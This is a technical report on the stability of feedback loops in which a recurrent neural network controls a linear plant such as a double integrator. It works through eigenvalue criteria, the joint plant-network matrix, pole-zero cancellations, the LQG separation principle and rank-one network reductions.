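# Stability of closed-loop systems in which a recurrent neural network controls a linear plant

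## The plant, the recurrent network and the meaning of stability

A feedback controller measures some part of a physical system and turns the measurement into an input, such as a force or a voltage, that steers the system. Engineers call the controlled system the plant. The controller can be a recurrent neural network, whose units carry an internal state from one time step to the next. The network then receives the plant's output and sends its own output back as the plant's input, which forms a closed loop. Such loops occur in robotics and in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns from rewards or costs. They also occur in neuroscience, where researchers train recurrent networks on movement tasks as models of the brain.

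The basic question about any closed loop is whether it is stable, meaning that its state returns to the target after a disturbance instead of moving ever further away. Stability cannot be judged from the network alone, because a controller can push the plant in the right direction at every step and still cause growing oscillations. If the plant and network are both linear, the eigenvalues of a single matrix determine exactly whether the loop is stable.

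### A linear plant that drifts

A state-space model describes a plant by a short list of numbers, the state x, which together with the future inputs fixes everything the plant will do. In discrete time a linear plant has the form

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t,  y_t = C x_t

where u is the input and y the measured output. The matrix A carries the state forward by one step, B describes how the input enters, and C picks out what the sensors measure.

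The standard example is the double integrator, a unit mass on a frictionless track with a force acting on it. Its state is position and velocity. The force accumulates into velocity and velocity accumulates into position, hence the name. Bernstein and Rao (2001) count it among the most fundamental systems in control applications, since it represents motion along one line or about one axis. Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, use it to study how recurrent networks learn to control, with

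A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]],  B = [0, 1]ᵀ,  C = [1, 0].

The next position is the present position plus the present velocity, and the next velocity is the present velocity plus the force. Only the position is measured. A force applied at time t therefore changes the velocity at t+1 but the position only at t+2, a delay that causes problems later.

With no force applied, t steps multiply the state by Aᵗ = [[1, t], [0, 1]], so the velocity stays constant and the position after t steps is the initial position plus t times the initial velocity. Ger and Barak start the mass with position and velocity anywhere between −2 and 2, and the network's task is to bring both to zero within episodes of 50 steps. Without a controller, a mass that starts at the maximum speed of 2 ends the episode about 100 units from where it began.

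### Why eigenvalues decide

Any linear system without outside input obeys x_{t+1} = M x_t for some matrix M, so x_t = Mᵗx_0. The effect of Mᵗ is hard to picture in general but simple along an eigenvector, a direction v that M only rescales. If Mv = λv, then Mᵗv = λᵗv. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, call the solution x_t = λᵗv a mode. When M has a full set of eigenvectors, every starting state is a weighted sum of them, and x_t is the same sum with each term multiplied by its λᵗ.

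After t steps, a mode with eigenvalue λ has been multiplied by λᵗ. Over 50 steps, an eigenvalue of 0.9 shrinks its mode to about half a per cent of its initial size, while an eigenvalue of 1.1 enlarges it 117 times. A negative eigenvalue flips the sign of its mode at every step. Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in conjugate pairs, with absolute value r and angles ±θ. The two terms of a pair add up to a real oscillation of the form rᵗcos(θt), which completes a cycle every 2π/θ steps and dies out only if r < 1.

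In discrete time, every initial state therefore decays to zero exactly when all eigenvalues of M lie strictly inside the unit circle. Equivalently, the spectral radius ρ(M), which is the largest absolute value of the eigenvalues, is below 1. From here on, "stable" means that every initial state decays to zero. The textbook term is "asymptotically stable", and the definition that Dahleh and colleagues give also requires a state that starts near the target to stay near it on the way. Linear systems that decay always meet this second requirement.

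The requirement to stay near allows a disturbance to grow for some time before it decays. The same lecture notes point out that the eigenvalues can all lie inside the unit circle while the norm of the matrix is arbitrarily large. The eigenvalues determine whether a disturbance eventually decays, but they do not limit its growth in the first few steps.

For a system in continuous time, ẋ = Fx, each mode evolves as e^{μt}, where μ is an eigenvalue of F. A mode decays when the real part of μ is negative, so the system is stable when all eigenvalues lie in the left half of the complex plane. This rule is easily confused with the unit-circle rule when a computer simulates a continuous system in small steps. Euler's method, the simplest scheme, replaces ẋ = Fx with x_{t+1} = (I + Δt·F)x_t, whose eigenvalues, 1 + Δt·μ, must lie inside the unit circle for stability. Ger and Barak repeat their experiments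 with a continuous-time network in Euler steps of 0.1, and state the left-half-plane rule beside the resulting spectra. But the matrix they print advances the loop by one discrete step, so the unit circle is the right test. Stable eigenvalues of such a matrix are often near 0.95, and the left-half-plane rule would wrongly class them as unstable because their real parts are positive.

If an eigenvalue lies exactly on the unit circle, stability depends on the eigenvectors. If each eigenvalue on the circle has as many independent eigenvectors as its multiplicity, the corresponding modes neither grow nor decay and the system is marginally stable. If eigenvectors are missing, the powers of M contain terms such as tλ^{t−1}. On the circle these terms grow with t, which Dahleh and colleagues describe as polynomial growth. Inside the circle they still decay, because λᵗ shrinks faster than t grows.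 The double integrator without a controller has this polynomial growth. Both its eigenvalues equal 1 but share one eigenvector (a mass at rest), so Aᵗ contains the entry t. The same t appears in the continuous-time version, which Chen treats in *Linear Systems* as an unstable moving mass.

### Feedback from the whole state

Suppose for the moment that the controller measures both position and velocity and applies u_t = −k₁·position − k₂·velocity. The gain k₁ acts like a spring and k₂ like a damper. With K = [k₁, k₂], the loop's matrix is

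M = A − BK = [[1, 1], [−k₁, 1 − k₂]]

and its eigenvalues are the roots of

λ² − (2 − k₂)λ + (1 − k₂ + k₁) = 0.

Substituting λ = 1 + μ gives μ² + k₂μ + k₁ = 0, the characteristic equation of a damped spring with stiffness k₁ and damping k₂. Any positive k₁ and k₂ would make the system stable in continuous time, but in discrete time 1 + μ must lie inside the unit circle, so the gains also have upper limits.

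Those limits follow from a standard test: both roots of a quadratic λ² + a₁λ + a₀ lie inside the unit circle exactly when the quadratic is positive at λ = 1 and at λ = −1 and a₀ is less than 1. Here the value at 1 is k₁, the value at −1 is 4 − 2k₂ + k₁, and a₀ < 1 means k₁ < k₂. Together,

0 < k₁ < k₂ < 2 + k₁/2.

The stable pairs of gains form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0, 2) and (4, 4). The spring must pull towards the target, the damper gain must be larger than the spring gain, and the damping must not be so strong that the velocity reverses and grows at each step.

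Ger and Barak divide the unstable remainder of the plane into two regions. When k₂² < 4k₁ the eigenvalues are a complex pair with squared absolute value 1 − k₂ + k₁, which exceeds 1 as soon as k₁ exceeds k₂; the mass then swings about the target with growing amplitude. Elsewhere outside the triangle the eigenvalues are real and at least one has absolute value 1 or more. With a negative k₁ that eigenvalue is above 1 and the mass runs off to one side, while with too large a k₂ it is below −1 and the velocity changes sign at each step, growing as it does. A few pairs of gains show the range:

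| k₁ | k₂ | Eigenvalues | ρ | Motion of the mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | drifts at constant velocity |
| −0.1 | 0 | 1.316, 0.684 | 1.316 | runs away to one side |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 ± 0.316i | 1.049 | swings ever wider |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.75 ± 0.194i | 0.775 | swings and settles |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.887, 0.113 | 0.887 | settles without swinging |
| 1 | 2 | 0, 0 | 0 | stops at the target in two steps |
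| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.959, −1.459 | 1.459 | reverses each step, ever faster |

The pair (1, 2) also shows the early growth mentioned above. The state starts at position 1 and velocity 1, doubles in size to (2, −2), and then goes to (0, 0).

Gains exist for every one of these behaviours because the double integrator is controllable. Rutgers' *Controllability and Observability* defines a plant as controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any initial state to any desired final state in finite time. For the double integrator, two inputs are enough. FBSwiki's *State Feedback*, which uses the near-synonym "reachable", states that feedback from the full state can then place the eigenvalues wherever the designer likes. Here the required gains are k₁ = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) and k₂ = 2 − λ₁ − λ₂. For instance, k₁ = 0.04 and k₂ = 0.4 put both eigenvalues at 0.8.

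### Position alone, and why the controller needs memory

The controller in Ger and Barak's task has no velocity sensor, so it measures only part of the state, which control theorists call partial observation. Pushing against the measured position alone, which sets k₂ = 0, cannot stabilize the plant because the eigenvalues become 1 ± √(−k₁). A positive k₁ gives a complex pair with absolute value √(1 + k₁), which is above 1. A negative k₁ gives a real eigenvalue above 1, and k₁ = 0 leaves the plant drifting. At k₁ = 0.1, the swings grow about elevenfold over 50 steps.

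University of Illinois' *Control Design Using Root Locus* derives the closed-loop response K/(s² + K) for a continuous double integrator under position feedback with gain K. Its poles, the counterparts of the eigenvalues, are at ±i√K on the imaginary axis, so the mass oscillates forever at constant amplitude, like a spring without friction. In discrete time, the lag between measuring and moving makes the oscillation grow. Neither version settles because neither has damping.

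Damping requires the velocity, which cannot be determined from a single position reading. A mass at position 1 may be moving in either direction, and the two cases call for different forces. A plant is observable if its inputs and outputs over some stretch of time determine its initial state uniquely. For the double integrator, two successive position readings are enough. Observability fails in an example from Dahleh and colleagues, where an oscillating particle's position is sampled at intervals of exactly half its period (or a multiple of that) and further readings never reveal the velocity.

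For the double integrator the reconstruction is short. The difference between the present reading and the last one is the velocity one step ago, and adding the last push brings it up to date, so the present velocity is y_t − y_{t−1} + u_{t−1}. Putting this in place of the missing measurement gives the control law

u_t = −k₁y_t − k₂(y_t − y_{t−1} + u_{t−1}).

From the second step on, this produces exactly the same forces as full-state feedback, but the controller has to store two numbers, its last reading and its last output. More generally, a controller that receives only some outputs needs memory to recover the full state, as Gu, Yin and colleagues (2021) note in *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems*. A controller with its own internal state is called a dynamic controller.

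A recurrent network is one. The network that Ger and Barak train follows

h_{t+1} = φ(W h_t + m y_{t+1}),  u_t = zᵀh_t

where the hidden state h lists the activity of N units (100 in their experiments). The recurrent weights W feed the old hidden state into the new one, the vector m feeds in the measurement, and the vector z reads out the control. The activation function φ acts on each unit separately; theirs is tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The output enters the plant with a plus sign, so a force that pulls the mass back corresponds to a negative gain.

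Replacing φ by the identity makes the network linear, and its memory can then be written out. Starting from h = 0, the control is

u_t = (zᵀm)y_t + (zᵀWm)y_{t−1} + (zᵀW²m)y_{t−2} + …

which is a weighted sum of all positions so far. If W is zero, only the first term remains and the network is back to the hopeless position-only policy with k₁ = −zᵀm. Everything it can infer about velocity has to pass through W.

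Two hidden units, one holding the last output and one holding the last reading, are enough to reproduce the control law above if W = [[−k₂, k₂], [0, 0]], m = [−(k₁ + k₂), 1]ᵀ and z = [1, 0]ᵀ. With k₁ = 0.1 and k₂ = 0.5, these weights bring the mass to rest using only position readings. A designer who has the plant's equations can write the weights down directly, whereas training has to find equivalent ones by trial and error. Gu and colleagues observe that linear dynamic controllers, which include linear networks, suffice when the plant is linear and the objective is known and can be put in convex form. They use nonlinear networks because their rewards are unknown and their plants are partly nonlinear. For a linear network, the eigenvalue criterion applies to the whole loop if the plant state and hidden state are stacked into one vector and a joint matrix replaces M.

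### Two meanings of "open loop"

To a control engineer, "closed-loop" describes a controller in operation. A control textbook from Pearson defines control as closed-loop if the controller uses the measured output to compute its action, and open-loop if it does not. Open-loop control cannot stabilise the double integrator. A sequence of pushes fixed in advance shifts every trajectory by the same amount, so an error in the assumed starting velocity makes the position error grow just as it would with no controller.

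In work on recurrent networks, "closed-loop" can instead describe training. In Ger and Barak's open-loop setup, a student network receives white noise as input and learns to copy the outputs that a teacher network, already trained on the task, produces for the same noise. The plant is not involved, and the student's outputs have no effect on its later inputs. In closed-loop training, the network acts on the plant from the beginning, so its errors affect the measurements it receives next. After either kind of training, the network does closed-loop control in the engineer's sense, and the same eigenvalues determine whether it succeeds.

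## Combining plant and network into one matrix

The plant's next state depends partly on the network's hidden state, which sets the force, and the network's next hidden state depends partly on the plant's next output. The plant state and hidden state together, (x_t, h_t), are therefore enough to compute both updates. If the network is linear, a single matrix advances the pair by one step.

### Deriving the joint matrix

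With φ equal to the identity, the network follows h_{t+1} = W h_t + m y_{t+1} and applies the force u_t = zᵀh_t. Putting that force into the plant's equation gives

x_{t+1} = A x_t + Bzᵀh_t.

The sensor then reads y_{t+1} = Cx_{t+1} = CA x_t + CBzᵀh_t, and the network takes this in through m:

h_{t+1} = mCA x_t + (W + mCBzᵀ)h_t.

Stacking x on top of h turns the two lines into s_{t+1} = P s_t with the joint matrix

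P = [[A, Bzᵀ], [mCA, W + mCBzᵀ]].

The top row combines the plant's own dynamics with the force applied by the network. In the bottom row, mCA feeds in the sensor reading the plant would have produced with no force applied, W carries forward the network's previous state, and mCBzᵀ feeds in the effect of the network's last force on the reading. For a plant with n states and a network with N units, the matrix has size n + N, which is 102 for the double integrator and a network of 100 units. The loop is stable exactly when ρ(P) < 1. Texas A&M's *State Feedback and Observers II* states the continuous-time version of this criterion.

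Ger and Barak's joint matrix has W alone in the lower right corner. This is correct for their plant, where a force changes the velocity first and the sensor reads only the position, so CB = 0. The extra term returns if the input can reach the sensor within one step. This happens if the sensor reads velocity instead (C = [0, 1], so CB = 1). It also happens with the position sensor if the force acts steadily throughout each time step. The mass then moves an extra half unit per unit of force, so B becomes [½, 1]ᵀ and CB = ½.

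A plant with one state and a network with one unit show how much the term matters. Let the plant be x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t with y_t = x_t, so that its state grows by 20% per step without control, and let W = 0.5. The weights m and z affect the eigenvalues only through their product. For mz = −1.1, the correct matrix has the characteristic equation λ² − 0.6λ + 0.6 = 0 and spectral radius 0.77, so the closed loop is stable. Without the term, the equation becomes λ² − 1.7λ + 1.92 = 0 and the spectral radius becomes 1.39, which would wrongly imply that the closed loop is unstable.

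The shortened matrix can also wrongly indicate that an unstable loop is stable. At mz = −0.09, the true loop has an eigenvalue of 1.024 and slowly diverges, while the shortened matrix gives 0.970.

### When the network takes its reading

The derivation assumed that the network can read the sensor and act on the reading within the same time step. A slower controller acts on the reading from one step earlier, h_{t+1} = W h_t + m y_t, and its joint matrix is simpler:

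P = [[A, Bzᵀ], [mC, W]].

Zheng, Tang and Li (2021), in *Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control*, use this block form for a general linear dynamic controller. Their main text is in continuous time, where "the next reading" has no meaning and the two conventions coincide. In discrete time they are different loops, and the same weights can succeed in one and fail in the other. For the scalar plant above with W = 0.5:

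| mz | ρ, current reading | ρ, previous reading | ρ, current reading with mCBzᵀ left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.09 | 1.024 | 1.030 | 0.970 |
| −0.3 | 0.775 | 0.949 | 0.980 |
| −1.1 | 0.775 | 1.304 | 1.386 |

With the current reading, the loop is stable for any mz between −3.3 and −0.1. With the previous reading, the range shrinks to between −0.4 and −0.1, because a strong correction that arrives a step late overshoots. Analysing weights trained under one convention with the other convention's matrix can therefore give the wrong answer about stability.

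The repeated 0.775 in the table has a simple cause. For the current reading P factors as

P = [[I, 0], [mC, I]] · [[A, Bzᵀ], [0, W]],

and the first factor has determinant 1. The product of all the eigenvalues of P is therefore det A · det W, whatever m and z are. Here it is 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, and a complex pair with product 0.6 has absolute value √0.6 = 0.775. The factorisation also gives a quick way to reject a network: if det A · det W has absolute value 1 or more, no choice of input and output weights can make the loop stable.

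Control textbooks usually write the controller in a third form, with a direct path from measurement to force beside the path through memory. Texas A&M's version has the joint matrix [[A + BD_cC, BC_c], [B_cC, A_c]], in which D_c is the gain of the direct path. A network that uses the current reading belongs to this type. Subtracting the newest reading from the hidden state, g_t = h_t − m y_t, leaves

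g_{t+1} = W g_t + Wm y_t,  u_t = zᵀg_t + (zᵀm)y_t,

so the direct gain is the overlap zᵀm and everything else passes through W. Changing coordinates from h to g leaves the eigenvalues of P as they were.

According to Texas A&M, a controller with n − 1 states is always enough to place the joint eigenvalues anywhere if the plant has n states and is controllable and observable. The double integrator has two states, so it needs only one controller state. A single recurrent unit still cannot stabilize it, because the unit's direct gain zm and memory path zWm cannot be set independently. With W = w, the three eigenvalues of P have sum 2 + w and product w, so the sum minus the product is always 2. For three eigenvalues strictly inside the unit circle (all real, or one real and a complex pair), this difference is always less than 2. The network in the previous section shows that two units are enough.

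For a network in continuous time, τḣ = −h + Wh + my, an Euler step of length Δt with τ = 1 replaces W by (1 − Δt)I + ΔtW and m by Δt·m. The joint matrix becomes

P = [[A, Bzᵀ], [Δt·mCA, (1 − Δt)I + Δt(W + mCBzᵀ)]],

where A and B are now the plant's matrices for a step of Δt. Ger and Barak use this matrix with Δt = 0.1, again without the CB term, which is again zero for their plant. The choice of timing matters less here. Since A differs from the identity by an amount proportional to Δt, and B is itself proportional to Δt, reading the present position or the next one changes P only by terms of order Δt². A step of 0.1 makes these terms small, but a loop whose eigenvalues lie very close to the unit circle can still change from stable to unstable because of them.

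### The characteristic equation

The eigenvalues of P solve det(λI − P) = 0, a determinant of size n + N. A Schur complement splits it into a plant part and a network part. If a block matrix has an invertible upper left block, its determinant equals the determinant of that block times the determinant of what remains of the lower right block after elimination. Applied to λI − P, for any λ that is not an eigenvalue of A, this gives

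det(λI − P) = det(λI − A) · det(λI − W − mCBzᵀ − mCA(λI − A)⁻¹Bzᵀ).

The last two terms combine, because CB + CA(λI − A)⁻¹B = λC(λI − A)⁻¹B. Writing G(λ) = C(λI − A)⁻¹B, the characteristic equation is

det(λI − A) · det(λI − W − λG(λ)mzᵀ) = 0.

G is the plant's transfer function, so an input λᵗ produces the output G(λ)λᵗ, plus any motion due to the starting state. For the double integrator, G(λ) = 1/(λ − 1)², and the second determinant becomes the one in Ger and Barak's appendix.

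Since mzᵀ has rank one, the network part simplifies further:

det(λI − A) · det(λI − W) · (1 − G(λ)H(λ)) = 0,  H(λ) = λzᵀ(λI − W)⁻¹m.

H is the network's transfer function from reading to force. If the network acts on the previous reading, the leading factor λ drops out. Apart from cancellations, λ is an eigenvalue of the loop when G(λ)H(λ) = 1, that is, when a signal λᵗ passes through the network and then the plant and comes back unchanged. The eigenvalues of A and W affect whether this condition holds but do not determine it on their own. If W has rank one, the hidden state stays in a plane, so H depends on only a few overlaps between weight vectors. *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs* (Ger and Barak, 2026) uses this restriction to a plane to reduce the network to two variables.

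Two stable parts can therefore make an unstable loop. On its own, a plant with a = 0.9 and B = C = 1 loses a tenth of its state per step, and a network with W = 0.5 and mz = 0.1 loses half. Their joint matrix has trace 1.5 and determinant 0.45, so its eigenvalues are 1.085 and 0.415. Because the larger eigenvalue exceeds 1, a disturbance grows about sixtyfold in 50 steps.

The instability can be explained at λ = 1, which corresponds to a constant signal. A constant input of 1 raises the plant's output to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and a constant reading of 1 raises the network's output to 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. A constant signal therefore doubles and keeps its sign each time it goes around the loop, so the plant and network keep amplifying each other's output. The loop is stable only if mz is below 0.05, the value at which the signal returns at its original size. Very negative values of mz also make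 the loop unstable, by causing growing oscillations.

Two unstable parts can likewise make a stable loop. A plant with a = 1.2 diverges on its own, as does a network with W = −1.1 that acts on the previous reading. When they are coupled with mz = −1.32, their joint eigenvalues are 0 and 0.1. The spectrum of W, which researchers often check in recurrent networks, is therefore a poor guide to whether the network is a safe controller.

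### Why the plant's eigenvalues drop out

An eigenvalue of A need not be an eigenvalue of P, even though it makes the factor det(λI − A) at the front of the characteristic equation zero. Ger and Barak's appendix treats the zeros of this factor as eigenvalues of P, listing the solutions of (1 − λ)² = 0 beside those of the second determinant. If this were correct, P would have an eigenvalue of 1 whatever the network, and no network could stabilise the double integrator.

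The Schur formula is not valid at those points, because λI − A has no inverse there. The second determinant contains G(λ), which becomes infinite exactly where the first factor vanishes, and the product stays finite. Multiplying out before setting λ to anything avoids the trap. With N(λ) = C adj(λI − A)B, where adj is the adjugate (the determinant times the inverse, which exists even where the inverse does not), the polynomial is

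det(λI − P) = det(λI − A)det(λI − W) − λN(λ)·zᵀadj(λI − W)m.

At an eigenvalue of A, the first term is zero and the second generally is not. For the double integrator, N = 1, so the value at λ = 1 is −zᵀadj(I − W)m. If W has no eigenvalue at 1, this value is zero only when the network's steady response to a constant position is zero. With no steady response, no lasting force acts on a mass at rest away from the target, and it stays where it is. The cubic that Ger and Barak derive for rank-one networks has no spurious factor, so the error does not affect their later results.

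The two-unit network from the previous section shows the cancellation at work. With the double integrator it gives

det(λI − P) = λ²(λ² − (2 − k₂)λ + 1 − k₂ + k₁).

The bracketed factor is the characteristic polynomial for full-state feedback, and the two extra eigenvalues are zero. At λ = 1 the whole expression equals k₁, so 1 is no longer an eigenvalue when k₁ is nonzero. If k₁ = 0, an eigenvalue of 1 returns because the network measures velocity and slows the mass but applies no force that returns it to the origin.

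Antsaklis (2011), in *Fundamental Characteristics of Feedback Mechanisms*, calls this replacement the fundamental property of feedback. He says that closing the loop removes the plant's old dynamics whatever the controller, and that the choice of controller only determines whether the new dynamics are good. In his example, the plant has poles at 0, −1 and −2, and even a tiny feedback gain moves all three. The claim does not hold for modes that the sensor cannot detect or the input cannot influence, which keep their eigenvalues. For example, if Av = λv and Cv = 0, the mode v does not affect the sensor's output. Then P maps (v, 0) to λ(v, 0), so λ remains an eigenvalue for every possible network.

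### Unstable modes that the outputs do not show

The network can have unreachable parts too. Suppose the two-unit controller gains a third unit that reads the position, feeds itself with weight 1.1, and has a readout weight of zero. The mass still moves exactly as before and comes to rest, and the force goes to zero. But P gains an eigenvalue of 1.1, and the third unit's activity keeps growing. A training loss like Ger and Barak's, which counts only the position and velocity of the mass, does not penalise this growth. If a later weight update gives the unit a small readout weight, its growing activity enters the force.

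Watching the force alone can be worse, because the force can decay while the plant's state grows. Suppose a network controls the scalar plant with a = 1.2 by the rule u_t = 0.5(y_t − 1.2y_{t−1}). The term in brackets subtracts the plant's own growth from the reading, so after the first step it equals the previous force. The force therefore halves at every step and soon looks like that of a controller whose plant has settled, while the plant's state grows by 20% per step. The joint eigenvalues are 1.2, 0.5 and 0. In transfer-function terms, H has a zero at λ = 1.2 that cancels the pole of G there, so neither appears in the product GH.

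Engineers call this an unstable pole-zero cancellation. LibreTexts' *External Stability* gives the example of a continuous-time loop of two blocks with transfer functions (s − 1)/(s + 1) and −1/(s − 1). The response from the first block's external input to its output is (s − 1)/(s + 2), which looks stable. But a disturbance entering at the second block produces a response with a pole at s = 1, which grows like eᵗ. Writing the two blocks as one state-space system gives eigenvalues of −2 and 1, so the joint matrix reveals the instability without having to guess which input and output to test.

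The University of Illinois' *Beware of Pole-Zero Cancellations!!* gives a starker example, in which a system with the transfer function 1/(s + 3) contains an unstable second state, ẋ₂ = 100x₂, that does not appear in the output. For this reason, the University of Illinois' *Pole-Zero Cancellations and Stability* defines internal stability by the eigenvalues of the system matrix instead of the poles of a transfer function. The two tests agree if a system is controllable and observable, but a trained network with many more units than its task requires rarely has either property.

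A simulation can also miss a growing mode if the starting state does not contain it. Texas A&M's *State Feedback and Observers III* simulates a three-state plant together with an observer, a model that runs alongside the plant and estimates its state. From the starting state (0, −1, −2), the estimate converges to the true state. From (1, 2, 3), the state reaches about 5 × 10⁸ within 20 seconds, and the estimation error exceeds 10⁷. The plant has a continuous-time eigenvalue of 1, and a starting state with a first coordinate of zero does not excite that mode, so the first test could not have revealed the observer's failure. The lecture attributes this failure to a lack of robustness.

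Some eigenvalues are harmless even though no controller can move them. In Ger and Barak's second task, the network makes a cursor track a target whose motion is a sum of sinusoids at four frequencies. To represent this task with one matrix, they add the target's equations to the stacked system. The target influences the network, but nothing influences the target, so P is block triangular and the target contributes eight eigenvalues on the unit circle whatever the weights are. P can therefore never satisfy ρ(P) < 1, and the relevant test is whether the block containing only the plant and network has a spectral radius below 1.

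### The classical controller is a linear recurrent network

Control theory had a recipe for controllers with memory long before anyone trained one. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem assumes a linear plant with Gaussian noise in its motion and its measurements, and asks for the controller with the lowest average quadratic cost of state and force. The optimal controller runs an observer,

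x̂_{t+1} = A x̂_t + B u_t + L(y_t − C x̂_t),

and applies the force u_t = −K x̂_t, treating the estimate x̂ as if it were the state. The term in brackets is the difference between the actual and the expected reading, and L determines how strongly that surprise corrects the estimate.

Substituting the force into the observer gives x̂_{t+1} = (A − BK − LC)x̂_t + L y_t. This is a linear recurrent network that acts on the previous reading, with the estimate as its hidden state and the weights

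W = A − BK − LC,  m = L,  zᵀ = −K.

Zheng and colleagues write the LQG controller in this form to treat it as one point in the space of all dynamic controllers. The LQG controller needs only as many hidden units as the plant has states. The optimal K depends only on the plant and the cost weights, and the optimal L only on the plant and the noise strengths, so a designer can compute either without knowing the other. Ger and Barak contrast this with training, in which a network must learn estimation, control and the plant's equations at the same time.

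The joint matrix [[A, −BK], [LC, A − BK − LC]] does not look easy to analyse, but one change of coordinates takes it apart. Replace the estimate by the estimation error e = x − x̂. The plant's equation becomes

x_{t+1} = A x_t − BK(x_t − e_t) = (A − BK)x_t + BK e_t.

Subtracting the observer's equation from the plant's cancels the force, which enters both equally, and leaves

e_{t+1} = (A − LC)e_t.

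In the coordinates (x, e) the joint matrix is [[A − BK, BK], [0, A − LC]]. The error's evolution does not depend on the state because the lower-left block is zero. Since the matrix is block triangular, its characteristic polynomial is the product of those of A − BK and A − LC. A change of coordinates preserves eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues of P are those of A − BK together with those of A − LC. Therefore any K that stabilises the plant under full measurement and any L that makes the error decay give a stable loop when combined, which is known as the separation principle.

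For the double integrator, K = [0.25, 1] and L = [1, 0.25]ᵀ give

A − BK = [[1, 1], [−0.25, 0]],  A − LC = [[0, 1], [−0.25, 1]].

Both have the characteristic polynomial (λ − 0.5)², so all four joint eigenvalues are 0.5. The network's own matrix, W = [[0, 1], [−0.5, 0]], has eigenvalues ±0.71i, so without input the network's activity would rotate with a period of four steps and decay. One cannot infer the joint eigenvalue of 0.5 from the eigenvalues of W alone.

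Systems with the same eigenvalues can move differently. Suppose the mass starts at rest at position 1, with an initial estimate of zero. The table gives its position under feedback from the measured state, under this controller, and under one with the same K but L = [2, 1]ᵀ, which puts both observer eigenvalues at zero.

| Step | Whole state measured | Observer at 0.5 | Observer at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
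| 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.31 | −0.06 | −0.75 |
| 6 | 0.11 | −0.59 | −0.44 |
| 8 | 0.04 | −0.51 | −0.17 |
| 10 | 0.01 | −0.30 | −0.06 |

With the whole state measured, the mass never crosses the target. With either observer it overshoots, because the observer predicts a first reading of 0, the actual reading is 1, and the observer corrects for the difference partly by estimating a velocity that the mass does not have. University of Illinois' *Separation Principle* recommends observer poles two to five times faster than the controller's, so that the loop behaves almost as it would with full measurement. The faster observer here settles sooner but overshoots further, because it changes its estimate more in response to the first error. According to the same notes, the separation holds only for linear systems. It also requires the observer to contain the plant's true A, B and C; otherwise,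 the terms in the error equation do not cancel.

The hidden state can estimate Tx, a fixed linear image of the plant's state x, instead of x itself. The Texas A&M proof of the principle covers any observer whose state converges to Tx. The two-unit network above fits this pattern even though it uses the current reading. After two steps its units hold the force and the position, so T has the rows −K and C. The network's two zero eigenvalues describe how quickly a wrong initial memory disappears.

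A working network's weights do not have to resemble the LQG weights. For any invertible matrix T, replacing W by TWT⁻¹, m by Tm and zᵀ by zᵀT⁻¹ produces the same forces from the same readings and leaves the joint eigenvalues unchanged. This symmetry is central to Zheng and colleagues' study of which weights stabilise a plant. A trained network of 100 units may thus implement a two-state observer in coordinates that make it unrecognisable from the individual weights. The weights that the network puts on past readings, zᵀm, zᵀWm and so on, are the same in all coordinates.

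## Reducing a large network to a few numbers that decide stability

With 100 units, the network that steers the double integrator has 10,000 recurrent weights, and the joint matrix has 102 eigenvalues. Far fewer numbers determine stability if the recurrent weight matrix W has low rank, and trained networks often come close to this. In *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues found that gradient descent changes the recurrent weights by low-rank matrices (the next section explains why). In the networks that Ger and Barak trained, W has one large eigenvalue, and the others cluster tightly near zero. If W has rank exactly one, three numbers determine whether the loop is stable.

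### A plane that contains all the activity

A rank-one matrix W = r sᵀ reads one number, sᵀh, from the hidden state and writes it back along one direction, r. The linear network then follows

h_{t+1} = r(sᵀh_t) + m y_{t+1}.

Whatever h_t was, the next hidden state is a combination of r and m. Any other component of the initial state disappears after one step. Writing h_t = a_t m + b_t r and comparing coefficients gives

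a_{t+1} = y_{t+1},  b_{t+1} = (sᵀm)a_t + (sᵀr)b_t.

The coefficient along m is simply the latest reading, so all the memory sits in b. Let c_t = (zᵀr)b_t be the part of the force that comes from memory. The whole network is then

u_t = d y_t + c_t,  c_{t+1} = p c_t + q y_t,

with d = zᵀm, p = sᵀr and q = (zᵀr)(sᵀm). The overlap d is the immediate reaction to a reading, q is the strength of its effect one step later, and p is the factor by which that effect changes with each further step:

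u_t = d y_t + q(y_{t−1} + p y_{t−2} + p² y_{t−3} + …).

As a transfer function this is H(λ) = d + q/(λ − p).

Ger and Barak count four overlaps, treating zᵀr and sᵀm as separate. In a linear loop only their product matters, since doubling r and halving s changes both overlaps but leaves W unchanged. The lengths of the vectors, and overlaps such as mᵀr, do not affect the motion. In their 2026 paper, Ger and Barak call such quantities "loss-invisible" and show that they still influence how further training changes the network.

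That paper uses coefficients along m and r, as this report does. The 2025 paper defines the two coordinates as the projections mᵀh and rᵀh but gives the matrix for the coefficients. For projections, that matrix is exact only if m and r are perpendicular unit vectors. Otherwise mᵀh_{t+1} equals |m|²y_{t+1} plus (mᵀr)(sᵀh_t), a term the matrix lacks. The eigenvalues in the 2025 paper are still correct because they follow from the matrix, not from the definition of the coordinates.

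### The cubic

Position, velocity and c now describe the loop completely, and the matrix that advances them is

[[1, 1, 0], [d, 1, 1], [q, 0, p]].

Its characteristic polynomial is ((λ − 1)² − d)(λ − p) − q, or multiplied out

λ³ − (p + 2)λ² + (2p + 1 − d)λ + (dp − p − q).

The full joint matrix has N + 2 eigenvalues. Substituting H into its characteristic equation gives this cubic times λ^{N−1}, so the other N − 1 eigenvalues are zero. These correspond to patterns of network activity that vanish immediately.

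The three coefficients determine d, p and q uniquely. For any three eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, λ₃, with complex ones in conjugate pairs, exactly one choice of the three numbers produces them:

p = λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ − 2,
d = 2p + 1 − (λ₁λ₂ + λ₁λ₃ + λ₂λ₃),
q = (2 − λ₁ − λ₂)(2 − λ₁ − λ₃)(2 − λ₂ − λ₃).

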